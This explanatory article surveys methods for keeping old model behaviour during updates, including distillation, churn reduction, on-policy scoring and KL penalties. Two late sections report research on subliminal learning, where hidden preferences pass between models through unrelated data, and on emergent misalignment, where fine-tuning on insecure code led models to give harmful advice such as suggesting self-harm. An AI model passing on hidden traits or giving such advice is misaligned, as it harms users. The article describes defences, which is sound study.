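The constant also makes the new categories too easy to predict in training, so the model learns them less well. To correct this, the method uses focal distillation from two teachers: the previous model and a separate new model that learned all the categories in the ordinary way. The results for ImageNet, going from 500 to 1,000 categories, were:

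| | Error, old categories | Error, all categories | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 28.4% | 32.9% | 9.2% |
| Focal distillation from the previous model | 27.7% | 32.7% | 8.1% |
| Constant only | 26.2% | 34.1% | 7.7% |
| Constant and two teachers | 24.7% | 32.8% | 6.1% |

The combination reduced negative flips by a third without raising the overall error, and was slightly more accurate on the old categories than the previous model, which had an error of 25.6%. However, developers have to train an extra model and find a suitable k, which was 1.5 for ImageNet and 4 for a smaller dataset.

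### When the definition of a label changes

In all the methods so far, a correct answer stays correct, but a change of policy makes some previously correct answers wrong. *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) presents SemReWrite, a method for this case. It applies to image classifiers whose labels have written definitions, when those definitions change. For example, a new rule might split "vehicle" into "car" and "truck".

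The SemReWrite paper proves that if the same kinds of images arrive before and after a definition changes, no test based on unlabelled images alone can detect the change better than chance. The recorded outputs don't help either, since they reflect only the old definition. SemReWrite therefore needs the old and new definitions in words, plus some images labelled under the new one, normally four for each changed concept.

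From these it estimates a number a between 0 and 1 for each image, which is high if the change probably affects that image. One part of the estimate is how much the predicted labels shift when the new definitions replace the old ones. The other comes from a small classifier trained on the newly labelled images. The method then matches the old model with this loss:

weighted average over images of KL(old model ‖ new model), on unchanged labels only, with weight 1 − a

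"On unchanged labels only" means that the method removes the changed labels and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the old model gave a street scene 0.6 for "vehicle", 0.3 for "bicycle" and 0.1 for "pedestrian", and only "vehicle" has a new definition. The method then trains the new model to match 0.75 for "bicycle" and 0.25 for "pedestrian". If a is 0.9, this image counts a tenth as much as one that the change certainly doesn't affect. On newly labelled images where the old answer conflicts with the new label, another loss term lowers the new model's probability for the old answer.

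Lamaakal and colleagues tested the method on changes they constructed from existing image collections, such as splitting, merging and redefining categories:

| | Accuracy where the label changed | Accuracy where it did not | Obsolete answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, unchanged | 51.6% | 94.2% | 41.8% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 84.7% | 80.1% | 13.6% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 76.2% | 92.1% | 24.6% |
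| SemReWrite | 88.9% | 93.4% | 7.9% |
| SemReWrite without matching the old model | 90.2% | 79.0% | 7.3% |
| SemReWrite without estimating which images are affected | 87.7% | 82.2% | 10.8% |

Learning without Forgetting, which matches all the old outputs, protected the unchanged labels but kept about a quarter of the obsolete answers. Fine-tuning removed more of the obsolete answers but didn't protect the unchanged labels. The last two rows show that SemReWrite needs both the old outputs and the estimate of where they still apply. The old model's 51.6% is surprisingly high for images whose correct label has changed, so the differences between methods are more informative than the absolute figures.

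The method depends on a clear new definition and on information visible in the input. Lamaakal and colleagues give the example of separating commercial from private vehicles by their registration, which no image-only method can do reliably. Selection also loses its advantage when the change affects nearly every input, because little is left to preserve.

### The case against selection

Selection treats the labels as the truth, and labels can be wrong or uncertain. Jiang and colleagues make this argument against an older method called the anchor loss, which Milani Fard and colleagues proposed in 2016. Where the previous model agrees with the label, the anchor loss trains on a mixture of the two:

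α × recorded probabilities + (1 − α) × label

Where they disagree, it ignores the previous model and trains on η × label, with η between 0 and 1.

Some refund requests may look identical to the model even though staff approve 60% of them and refuse 40%. A previous model that gives exactly these probabilities can't be improved on these requests. With α and η set to 1, the training target is (0.60, 0.40) for the 60% labeled "approve", where the label agrees with the previous model, and (0, 1) for the 40% labeled "refuse". The average target is 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.36 for "approve" and 0.64 for "refuse", so the new model would refuse all these requests, although approving them is right more often. Ordinary distillation would keep the probabilities at 0.60 and 0.40.

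The bias comes from giving the label extra weight whenever the two disagree. If η equals 1 − α, the label has the same weight in both cases and the average target is again in the ratio 0.60 to 0.40. Focal distillation also doesn't change the label's weight, so it avoids the bias in this example.

If someone has mislabelled a request that the previous model got right, any method that drops the previous model's output when it disagrees with the label removes the only evidence of the mistake. Keeping the output helps in this case because, with λ = 2 as in the arithmetic at the start of this section, a confident recorded output outweighs a wrong label.

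Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, distillation solves the problem of limiting churn. They also compared distillation with the anchor loss on 24 datasets. For each method, they chose the model with the lowest churn among those at least as accurate as a model trained from scratch. Distillation had lower churn on every dataset. On one dataset of small photographs, the new model disagreed with the old one on 29% of images with distillation and 46% with the anchor loss.

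Churn counts corrected mistakes as disagreements, so this measure favours methods that copy everything, although the accuracy requirement limits the effect. Distillation's advantage was also smaller when the previous model was poor. With a previous model trained on 1,000 examples, distillation was the best of eight methods in 84% of comparisons on handwritten characters and similar images. With one trained on 100 examples, distillation was best in 48% and the anchor loss in 24%. Ignoring the previous model where it contradicts the labels makes more sense when the model is usually wrong in those cases.

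### Traits that no reader would notice

Keeping only the old model's correct outputs may not remove everything developers want to leave behind. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up a preference from another model's text even when the text has no visible connection to that preference, which they called subliminal learning.

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, studied the effect in five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They instructed a teacher to favour an animal, such as the dragon, and had it write either sequences of numbers or solutions to school arithmetic problems. They deleted every sample that mentioned the animal, as well as any solutions with wrong answers, and fine-tuned a student on the rest. They then measured how likely the student was to begin its reply with that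 animal when asked questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

The probability rose by about 3 percentage points on average in both settings, but the increase varied widely. It rose by 13 points for Gemma-3-4B trained on arithmetic solutions and by 9 points for Qwen2.5-7B trained on numbers, while several other models hardly changed. Researchers have observed the effect both when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities and when it learns from text alone. So far it has occurred reliably only when teacher and student start from the same parameters.

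Retention usually meets that condition because the adapted model starts as a copy of the previous one. The copy already has the previous model's traits, so the likely danger is that recorded outputs will preserve a trait the update was meant to remove. This is an inference, since the experiments concern students that acquire a new trait.

Yanagisawa and colleagues reduced the effect by adding a penalty for KL divergence from the original base model, which had not received the instruction about the animal. They kept the penalty at full strength for the first of three passes through the data, then lowered it steadily to zero. This cut the average rise from 3.0 to 0.2 points for number sequences and from 3.3 to 0.9 for arithmetic solutions. The students' arithmetic scores still improved by 22.2 points, compared with 23.0 without the penalty, though Llama-3-8B gained about 7 points less. Applying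 the penalty early worked better than applying it late. Paraphrasing the data and freezing some of the model's layers worked less consistently.

The remedy is itself a form of retention, and it works because the reference model doesn't have the unwanted trait. If the previous model has the trait, matching it more closely will not help. Developers would need a reference model without it, either an earlier version or a different model.

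### A policy change, worked through

Suppose the retailer has the previous model's recorded probabilities for 10,000 past refund requests, along with the decisions staff made on them. The new 60-day rule affects only requests made between day 31 and day 60. The developers can sort the record like this:

| Requests | Number | Recorded output | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside days 31–60, old model right | 7,900 | Keep, with high weight | Keep |
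| Outside days 31–60, old model wrong | 500 | Keep, with low weight | Keep, after checking a sample |
| Days 31–60 | 1,200 | Drop | Relabel under the new rule |
| Date missing | 400 | Keep, weighted by the chance that the rule doesn't apply | Relabel if staff can find the date |

For the first two groups, focal distillation's weights of 6 and 1 are a reasonable starting point. The 500 apparent errors are worth checking because in some of them the model will have been right and the staff wrong. If the previous model's errors in this group follow a harmful pattern, such as refusing more requests written in poor English, the developers should drop those outputs too. They should then test the adapted model for the same pattern, since removing the visible cases may not remove the tendency.

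For days 31 to 60, the staff decisions are as obsolete as the model's outputs, because staff were following the old rule. The developers can't change every "refuse" to "approve", because staff would have refused some of these requests anyway, for instance when the customer had damaged the goods. The recorded probabilities don't show the reason for a refusal, so someone has to read the requests. If there is time to relabel only 300, leaving out the other 900 is better than training on their old answers.

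Matching only the unchanged labels, as SemReWrite does, would not help with this group. The new rule affects both "approve" and "refuse", which leaves only "refer to staff" unchanged. A single label always has a probability of 1 after rescaling, so there would be nothing to match.

Of the 9,600 dated requests, 1,200 (12.5%) fall between day 31 and day 60. If dates are missing at random, each of the 400 undated requests has an 87.5% chance of being unaffected, so the developers can weight its recorded output by 0.875. If customers tend to leave out the date when they are late, that weight is too high, and the developers should check a sample of the undated requests or drop them all.

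The developers also need to measure accuracy separately for the two kinds of request in the test set. If the test set has the same mix, a model that gets every unaffected request right and every request from days 31 to 60 wrong would still score about 88% overall.

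## Are stored answers enough for models that write text?

A classifier gives one label per input, but a language model generates hundreds of tokens for a single answer, and each token depends on the ones before it. An adapted model trained on the previous model's stored answers learns to continue the previous model's text, but not its own text when the two differ.

Suppose users often ask for a list of three points. The previous model always begins such an answer with a bullet, so every stored answer does too. After training on company documents, the adapted model sometimes begins with a paragraph instead. No stored answer shows how to switch from a paragraph to a list, so the model may keep writing paragraphs.

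Even a small chance of departing from the previous model at each token makes a departure likely in a long text. If the adapted model has a 1% chance at each token of writing something the previous model would not have written, it has a 13% chance of finishing a 200-token answer without doing so. Once it departs, it is continuing a text unlike any of the stored answers.

Researchers call training off-policy when the text comes from another model or an earlier version of the same model, and on-policy when the current model has just written the text. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a model's way of choosing its next step. *Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection* (2026) describes the weakness of off-policy training as a mismatch, because the model learns to continue text that another model wrote but has to continue its own when people use it.

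Stored answers still prevent much of the forgetting. Developers can get closer to the old behaviour by having the previous model score text that the adapted model has written. Under some conditions, they can store those scores too.

### Forward and reverse KL

The divergence used so far, KL(p‖q), puts the previous model's probabilities p first and is called forward KL. Reverse KL, KL(q‖p), puts the adapted model's probabilities first. Suppose the previous model gives two possible continuations a probability of 0.5 each, and the adapted model gives them 0.9 and 0.1:

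forward KL = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

reverse KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

Forward KL weights each continuation by its probability under the previous model, so it is large when the adapted model gives low probability to something the previous model often wrote. If the adapted model gave the second continuation zero probability, forward KL would be infinite, but reverse KL would be only 0.69.

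Reverse KL is large when the adapted model often writes something the previous model rarely wrote. If the previous model's probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01 and the adapted model's are 0.5 and 0.5, reverse KL is 1.61 and forward KL is 0.64. Reverse KL therefore penalizes new outputs more heavily, but forward KL is better at preserving the variety of the previous model's answers.

Developers can estimate forward KL over whole texts from stored texts that the previous model wrote, but to estimate reverse KL they need texts from the adapted model and the previous model's probabilities for them. At a single position in a text, they can compute either one if they have both models' probabilities for every possible next token, so some methods use forward KL on text the adapted model wrote.

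Developers can use the previous model in three main ways:

| | Who writes the training text | What the adapted model learns to match | Previous model needed during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored text | Previous model, in advance | The chosen tokens | No |
| Stored probabilities on stored text | Previous model, in advance | The probabilities at each token | No |
| Live scoring | Adapted model, as it trains | The previous model's probabilities for this new text | Yes |

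### The Thinking Machines experiment

*On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in October 2025, compares stored text with live scoring in a realistic update. The company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents and still followed instructions well. It started with Qwen3-8B, which had already learned to follow instructions, and trained the model further on the documents. It tested the model with questions about the documents and used IF-eval to check whether answers obeyed explicit instructions.

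| Stage | Questions about documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after live scoring by the original | 41% | 83% |

The chat data was a form of stored text, made by having the original Qwen3-8B write new answers to prompts from Tulu 3, a broad open collection of chat and instruction data. Mixing in these answers reduced the loss in instruction following from 40 points to 6, but the model learned less about the documents. Answers from the larger Qwen3-32B preserved chat skills less well than Qwen3-8B's own.

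No mixture kept the full 85%, not even one with 100% chat data. Training a small adapter instead of the whole model didn't prevent forgetting either, and the adapter learned less.

The company then ran a recovery phase with no documents in it. The adapted model wrote answers to Tulu 3 prompts, and the original Qwen3-8B computed how likely it would have been to write each token. Training rewarded each token by

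ln(original model's probability) − ln(adapted model's probability)

With the probabilities from the earlier example, the reward is −0.59 when the adapted model picks the continuation it overuses and +1.61 when it picks the one it underuses. Weighted by how often the model picks each, the average reward is −0.37. This is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, so raising the average reward lowers the divergence.

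This phase recovered four of the six points still missing. The score on the documents also rose, from 36% to 41%, although the teacher had almost no knowledge of them. The company describes this as transfer from chat skills to the knowledge test. The score probably rose because a model that follows instructions better also gives clearer answers about what it has learned.

Recovery may be less complete in other settings. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) tried the same remedy after fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, tool use and medical questions, but it restored only part of the lost ability.

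### Why a model can forget by training on its own answers

In another experiment, Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own answers to Tulu 3 prompts. The model's instruction-following score still fell at every practical learning rate (the step size in training).

The company's explanation is that the answers match the model's probabilities only on average. If a model gives two continuations a probability of 0.5 each, ten samples split evenly only about a quarter of the time. Training on a batch with seven of one and three of the other pulls the model towards 0.7 and 0.3. The stored answers then come from a slightly different model, so training on them gradually becomes off-policy, with the same accumulating errors.

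Storing probabilities along with the text removes this source of drift. The target at that position would be exactly 0.5 and 0.5, which an unchanged copy of the model would already match. But this wouldn't help with beginnings that the previous model never wrote.

### Storing scores for the new model's text

Live scoring takes a lot of compute because the teacher has to run throughout training. In *Lightning OPD*, Wu, Han and Cai (2026) tested whether the teacher's scores can be stored instead, using a larger model to teach a smaller one mathematics and programming. They first fine-tuned the student on answers written by a teacher. The student then wrote one answer to each training question, and the teacher computed the probability of every token in it. Wu, Han and Cai stored these probabilities and trained the student on the fixed answers without running the teacher again.

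Storing the scores did not reliably match live scoring. Wu and colleagues traced the problem to a common practice in which one model writes the fine-tuning answers and another does the scoring. Their remedy, which they call teacher consistency, is to use the same model for both.

In one test, Qwen3-32B wrote the fine-tuning answers for an 8-billion-parameter student. Using a different model, QwQ-32B, to score the text lowered accuracy on competition mathematics by 6.8 points with stored scores and 3.7 points with live scoring. Live scoring can partly recover the loss because the student keeps writing new text as it changes. With stored scores, training remains limited by the patterns in the original text.

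With a single teacher, stored scores worked at least as well as live ones for this student:

| | Mathematics | Programming | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning only | 50.8% | 40.8% | – |
| Live scoring | 55.6% | 44.2% | 120 |
| Stored scores | 57.0% | 46.7% | 30 |

The 30 hours include 10 for writing the answers and 4 for scoring them. Storing the scores also made it possible to train a 30-billion-parameter student on a single eight-GPU machine, which didn't have enough memory to hold the teacher as well.

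Wu and colleagues prove that the steps taken by the two kinds of training differ by at most a constant times √χ², where χ² measures how far the student has moved from the version that wrote the stored text. At the start χ² is zero, so the steps agree on average.

The limit becomes weak for long texts. According to *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), χ² is at least e^D − 1, where D is the KL divergence summed over all tokens. A divergence of 0.01 per token gives a χ² of at least 0.65 over 50 tokens, but at least 147 over 500. When χ² is that large, the theorem no longer guarantees that stored scores will work, though they may still work.

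#### Where one score per token fails

Sun and colleagues tested the method on questions that require several rounds of searching and reading. They trained a 4-billion-parameter student with each of two teachers, keeping to teacher consistency. The table gives the average F1 over five sets of questions. F1 is a score out of 100 for how well the words of an answer match the correct one.

| | Search-specialised teacher | General teacher (Qwen3-32B) | Training GPU hours, general teacher |
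|---|---|---|---|
| Before scoring | 47.8 | 45.2 | – |
| Live scoring | 49.6 | 48.4 | 146.0 |
| One stored score per token | 44.5 | 42.1 | 13.6 |
| Several stored scores per token | 50.5 | 49.5 | 13.8 |

With one stored score per token, the student ended up worse than before on all five sets, whichever teacher it had. This was partly because the student's text was further from what the teacher would write than in mathematics. The general teacher assigned 27% of tokens a probability at least a third lower than the student did, compared with 13% in mathematics.

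A single score also gives too little information about what the student should write instead. Suppose a teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the stored text contains the first, so the record holds only the 0.5. A student with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 matches that score but swaps the other two probabilities. Under live scoring, the student would sometimes write those other tokens too, and the teacher's scores would correct its probabilities. Sun and colleagues prove that the average correction over new samples is zero only when all the probabilities match.

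In the paper's experiments, the student's preferences between tokens became weaker and its divergence from the teacher grew. The paper describes the missing information as a possible cause but doesn't claim to have proved that it lowered the scores.

Their remedy stores the probabilities of several likely tokens at selected positions, plus one number for all the other tokens. The student trains with forward KL to match a blend of its own starting probabilities and the teacher's. This outperformed live scoring on average with both teachers and took about a tenth of the training time.

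Stored scores make the choice of teacher more important. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) points out that training uses the same scores repeatedly, so errors in them matter more.

#### What this means for retention

These experiments measure how well a student learns a new skill, so applying their results to retention is an inference. Developers would also have to change the order of work. They would train the adapted model on the new material, have it answer the validation prompts, and then have the previous model score those answers, so they would need to keep the previous model until then.

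Teacher consistency also suggests that any chat answers mixed into the new material should come from the previous model, even if a stronger one is available. This fits the finding that Qwen3-8B's own answers preserved its chat skills better than answers from Qwen3-32B did.

### Using the same model as teacher for the new task

A language model can often do a task when it sees an example, even if it can't do it unaided. Several methods use this ability to teach the model a new task, with the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees extra information, such as a correct answer, and the student learns to match the teacher's outputs without it. The training targets are then closer to what the model would already write, so training should disturb less of its earlier behaviour.

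Yang, Liu and colleagues published an early version in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024). Two more methods followed in early 2026, one from Shenfeld and colleagues and the other from Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* describes a fourth, Gold-Conditioned Distillation.

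| | Teacher | What only the teacher sees | Training text | Can developers store everything in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Original model | A reference answer | The teacher's rewritten answer | Yes |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Running average of the student | A worked example | The student's own answer | No |
| Padmanabhan and colleagues | Original model | The preceding sentences | The new documents | Yes |
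| Gold-Conditioned Distillation | Running average of the student | A reference answer | The reference answer | Only the text |

#### Rewriting the training answers

Yang and colleagues had the original model rewrite each training answer in its own words, then fine-tuned it on the rewritten answers. For mathematics problems, they kept the original answer if the rewritten one reached a different result. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat to write function calls, which are commands to other software. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its score on that task from 19.6% to 34.8% but lowered its arithmetic score from 29.4% to 21.5%. With rewritten answers, it scored 36.6% on function calls and 29.1% on arithmetic.

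Rewriting was less effective at protecting safety. After ordinary fine-tuning on arithmetic, the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely fell from 99.8% to 82.1%. With rewritten answers, it fell only to 87.1%.

#### Matching the teacher on the student's own text

Shenfeld and colleagues show the teacher a worked example for each question and train the student on answers the student has just written. Their derivation uses reverse KL, but they got the best results with forward KL at each token. On a tool-use task, the original model solved 42% of the problems without the worked example and all of them with it. The teacher's answers stayed closer to the original model (a KL divergence of 0.68) than those of a model fine-tuned on the examples (1.26).

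When they trained one model on three skills in turn, it kept each earlier skill while learning the next, whereas ordinary fine-tuning lost the earlier skills. They also trained the student on stored answers from the same teacher, either storing only the teacher's text or minimising a KL divergence on it. Both versions worked better than ordinary fine-tuning but not as well as training on the student's own text.

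Training took about 2.5 times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. The student also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text...", which make sense only from a teacher that was given a text. Ignoring the first few tokens of each answer during training mostly removed these phrases.

The method's success depends on how well the model can use an example. In the Qwen2.5 family, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning at 3 billion parameters, but did 4 points better at 7 billion and 7 points better at 14 billion.

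#### When the material is new to the model

A student model learns new facts poorly from its own answers, because nearly all of them are wrong at first. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* tests this with recent news that Llama-3.1-8B knew almost nothing about. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 48.3% on questions about the news but lowered the average on five older benchmarks from 66.0% to 60.5%. Shenfeld and colleagues' method kept that average at 65.1% but reached only 5.8% on the news. Gold-Conditioned Distillation, which applies the teacher's probabilities to the fixed reference answer, reached 45.8% on the news and kept the average at 61.9%.

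Shenfeld and colleagues got much better results with new facts. Their model answered 89% of questions about recent disasters with every detail right, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. They may have done better than the news experiment because their teacher was given both the source article and the answer, while the news experiment's teacher was given only the answer. When Shenfeld and colleagues gave their teacher only the article, the score fell to 75%, and with only the answer it was lower still.

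#### Learning from documents without writing anything

Padmanabhan and colleagues train on the new documents themselves rather than on generated text, splitting each document at sentence boundaries. The original model predicts a sentence after reading everything before it, and the student learns to make the same predictions from the sentence alone. To do this, the student has to absorb information from the earlier sentences. Neither the original model nor the text changes, so developers could record all the original model's predictions in advance.

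They tested the method on 5,000 invented news passages that contradict what models know. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

| | New facts | Following instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.5% | 80.7% | 49.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 40.9% | 65.8% | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning with a KL penalty | 40.1% | 69.8% | 27.6% |
| Fine-tuning on documents the model rewrote | 42.9% | 63.9% | 28.3% |
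| Fine-tuning, learning rate chosen to limit forgetting | 36.3% | 76.7% | 45.2% |
| Split documents, learning rate chosen to limit forgetting | 44.2% | 77.7% | 44.3% |

The last two rows use the learning rate that gave the best score on new facts while losing no more than about 5 points each on instructions, mathematics and programming. These two rows are the fair comparison. Forgetting is similar in both, but the model learns considerably more from the split documents.

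The KL penalty applies the basic method to the text of the new documents, with a weight of 0.1. It did little to preserve performance in mathematics, probably because news passages contain little information about how the model solves equations. Rewriting did not preserve instruction following here, although it had worked for Yang and colleagues with question-and-answer data.

This result also shows that the teacher's input and how fast the student learns can matter as much for limiting forgetting as training on the student's own text.

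### A theory of why hints disturb less

Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, analyze mathematically how self-distillation differs from fine-tuning. They represent reasoning as a path through a network of statements. Most steps only restate something in an equivalent form, and a few essential steps lead to a new idea. In their version of self-distillation, the teacher gets a hint that lists the essential steps of one correct solution, while fine-tuning uses the whole solution.

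Self-distillation provably changes the model's choices only at the points mentioned in the hint, while fine-tuning changes them at every point on the path, including routine steps that other tasks share. As fine-tuning continues, the probability of any old solution that conflicts with the new one approaches zero. If a model had ten equally likely ways to solve an old problem and six conflict with the new task, its success rate on the old problem falls to at most 40% of what it was. Under self-distillation, the essential steps the model learned for earlier tasks do not become less likely.

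The proof assumes that tasks conflict only in routine steps and that the model can already reach most of the points where an essential step is needed. A policy change, such as the retailer's new 60-day limit, alters an essential step, so the proof doesn't cover it. Self-distillation also preserves some of the model's original mistakes that fine-tuning on complete solutions can correct.

Uemura and Suzuki also trained Qwen3-1.7B on algebra and then on probability. With self-distillation, the model learned probability without losing algebra, but with fine-tuning it lost much of its algebra. They designed the training to follow the theory closely, giving hints only where the model went wrong, so the result supports the mechanism but doesn't show how common the mechanism is in ordinary updates.

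### The teacher must still have the old skills

Training a student on its own text does not prevent forgetting if the teacher has already forgotten. In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained two mathematics teachers from the same Qwen3-8B base model, one by fine-tuning on written solutions and the other by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. Fresh copies of the base model then learned from each teacher, using text the copies wrote themselves. The table gives the change in percentage points from the base model, with "other skills" averaged over seven benchmarks.

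| | Mathematics | Other skills |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on solutions | +16.00 | −2.83 |
| Own text, fine-tuned teacher | +13.02 | −4.14 |
| Reinforcement learning | +14.07 | +0.75 |
| Own text, reinforcement-learning teacher | +14.16 | +0.75 |
| Own text, base model shown a solution as teacher | −3.01 | −0.05 |

The student that learned from the fine-tuned teacher lost even more of its other skills than a model fine-tuned directly. A stronger teacher can't replace the previous model either. When Qwen2.5-7B learned from the Qwen3-8B base model, its average on other skills fell from 49.8% to 47.1%, although the teacher scored 51.4%.

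A teacher that changes along with the student can also destabilize training. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found that one form of self-distillation caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning and sometimes collapsed, because the teacher and student reinforced each other's errors. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training became unstable when the current student served as its own teacher. A frozen teacher was stable but taught the new task less well, so they use a running average.

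Developers who only want to restore old behaviour don't face this trade-off. In Thinking Machines Lab's recovery phase, the original model could stay frozen because the adapted model had already learned the new material from the documents.

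## How much is preserved, and what does it cost the new task?

A penalty for departing from the previous model's outputs can also slow or prevent learning of the new task. Two studies from 2026 measured this effect with similar KL penalties, computed on the new training examples rather than on a separate validation set. In one study, the adapted model learned nearly all the new material and kept nearly all the old, while in the other, the penalty stopped the model from learning some tasks at all.

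### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Kaplan and colleagues, who taught models the invented places described earlier, also ran an experiment with real facts, using questions such as "What is the capital of France?" They asked a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model each question 20 times, with different worked examples in the prompt each time. They counted a fact as known if the model always answered correctly and as unknown if it never did. They then trained the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and kept other known facts out of training to measure forgetting.

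Under ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on the held-out facts rose to 93% in the first pass or two, as the model learned the expected answer format. It then fell to 78% as the model learned the new facts. When the researchers left the new facts out of training, held-out accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the new facts caused the loss, not fine-tuning itself.

The version with a KL penalty first trained the model for one pass on known facts, then froze a copy as the teacher. The original model made a worse teacher because it hadn't learned the answer format, and a student penalized for diverging from it learned the new facts much more slowly.

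The table compares this method with several that restrict the model's weights instead of its outputs. Weight decay pulls all weights towards zero. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes more heavily for weights that matter more to the old answers. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, trains only a small adapter. Each row shows the method's best setting, except the last row, which uses the paper's default.

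| Method | Held-out old facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Penalty on distance from the teacher's weights | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| KL penalty on outputs | 90.8% | 93.4% |

The KL penalty reduced the loss of accuracy on old facts from 15 points to about 2, and lowered accuracy on new facts by 1.2 points. A much stronger setting of elastic weight consolidation raised accuracy on old facts to 86.9% but lowered it on new facts to 44.4%. Training only the model's attention layers kept 93.1% of the old facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones. That suits developers who want to change only the form of a model's answers.

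Accuracy fell more on facts that the model had recalled less reliably. On held-out questions that it had answered correctly in only some of the 20 trials, accuracy fell from about 64% to 43% under ordinary fine-tuning and to 58% with the penalty. In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, accuracy on reliably recalled facts was 11 to 12 points lower after ordinary fine-tuning than after a run without new facts. With the penalty, the gap was 2 to 3 points.

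Kaplan and colleagues repeated the comparison on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers in which facts appear only in passing. Accuracy on old facts started at 82% and ended at 79.5% with ordinary fine-tuning and 85.2% with the penalty. Another language model rated the two methods' answers about equal in quality. This evidence is weaker because the test had only 229 facts, so the gap is about 13 facts. Ordinary fine-tuning also reached 86.9% after three passes, the highest figure in any run, then dropped in the fourth. Stopping one pass earlier might have protected the old facts just as well, although answer quality was highest after the fourth.

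### Why similar facts suffer most

In the experiments with invented places, the model mostly forgot old facts that resembled the new ones. Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a memory that links a representation of each subject to an answer. As in Ren's formula, the side effect of a training step grows with an overlap, here between the representations of two subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy when the score of "Greece", or of any other country, exceeds that of "Italy".

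Thousands of new facts push the scores in different directions, and many of the pushes cancel. What remains typically grows with the square root of

number of new facts × average squared overlap

Doubling the overlap therefore does as much damage as quadrupling the number of facts. An answer that scores far above the alternatives can withstand a larger disturbance, which fits the finding that less firmly known facts are damaged more. The theory predicts which facts are most at risk, but not how many the model will lose.

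The answers have little effect on forgetting. When the researchers replaced the real countries used as answers with invented names or random codes, forgetting stayed at 38 to 41 points for realistic place names and at 4 points for coded place names.

This account also explains why penalizing weight changes worked poorly. The penalty limits how far the weights move, but not which facts the movement affects. In a test with 10,000 realistic invented places, forgetting stayed near 10 points with the penalty, the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. Matching the teacher's probabilities for its 76 most likely tokens at each position reduced forgetting to about 3 points, which was as effective as matching the whole vocabulary. Matching 76 random tokens did not reduce forgetting. To protect facts, developers may therefore need to store only the probabilities of the plausible answers.

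### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can damage a model's behaviour as well as its knowledge. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models to write code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting self-harm to someone who asked for everyday advice. This spread of harmful behaviour to unrelated tasks is called emergent misalignment. One partial explanation is that the model forgets the safe behaviour it learned earlier, so methods against forgetting might prevent it.

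In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) compared several such methods. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of harmful examples, covering insecure code and subtly bad legal, medical and security advice. A judge model counted harmful and incoherent answers to everyday questions. It also counted harmful answers to new questions in the trained subject, which shows how much the model learned from the examples. A good defence reduces harmful answers to everyday questions without reducing those in the trained subject, because a defence that blocks learning from these examples would probably block it on harmless tasks too.

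The KL penalty, which has a weight of 0.1, compares the adapted model with the original on the harmful examples themselves. The alternative, called interleaving, mixes ordinary questions with safe answers into the training data. Its three versions use random examples, selected examples, or random prompts with new answers written by the original model. The table averages the results over the four sets, with safe examples equal to 5% of the training data.

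| | Harmful, everyday questions | Incoherent, everyday questions | Harmful, trained subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Random safe examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Selected safe examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |
| Original model's own answers | 2.4% | 12.9% | 37.2% |

The KL penalty cut harmful everyday answers by more than 90% on every set and made the answers far more coherent, but the model learned only about half as much from the training data. None of the three kinds of safe examples reduced learning.

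Kaczér and colleagues selected examples by looking for answers to which the original model assigned a high probability but deliberately misaligned models assigned a low one. The misaligned models had been trained on other subjects, so a developer can use the method without knowing the harmful data in advance. Many of the top-ranked examples were refusals, which the researchers removed because they made the trained model less coherent.

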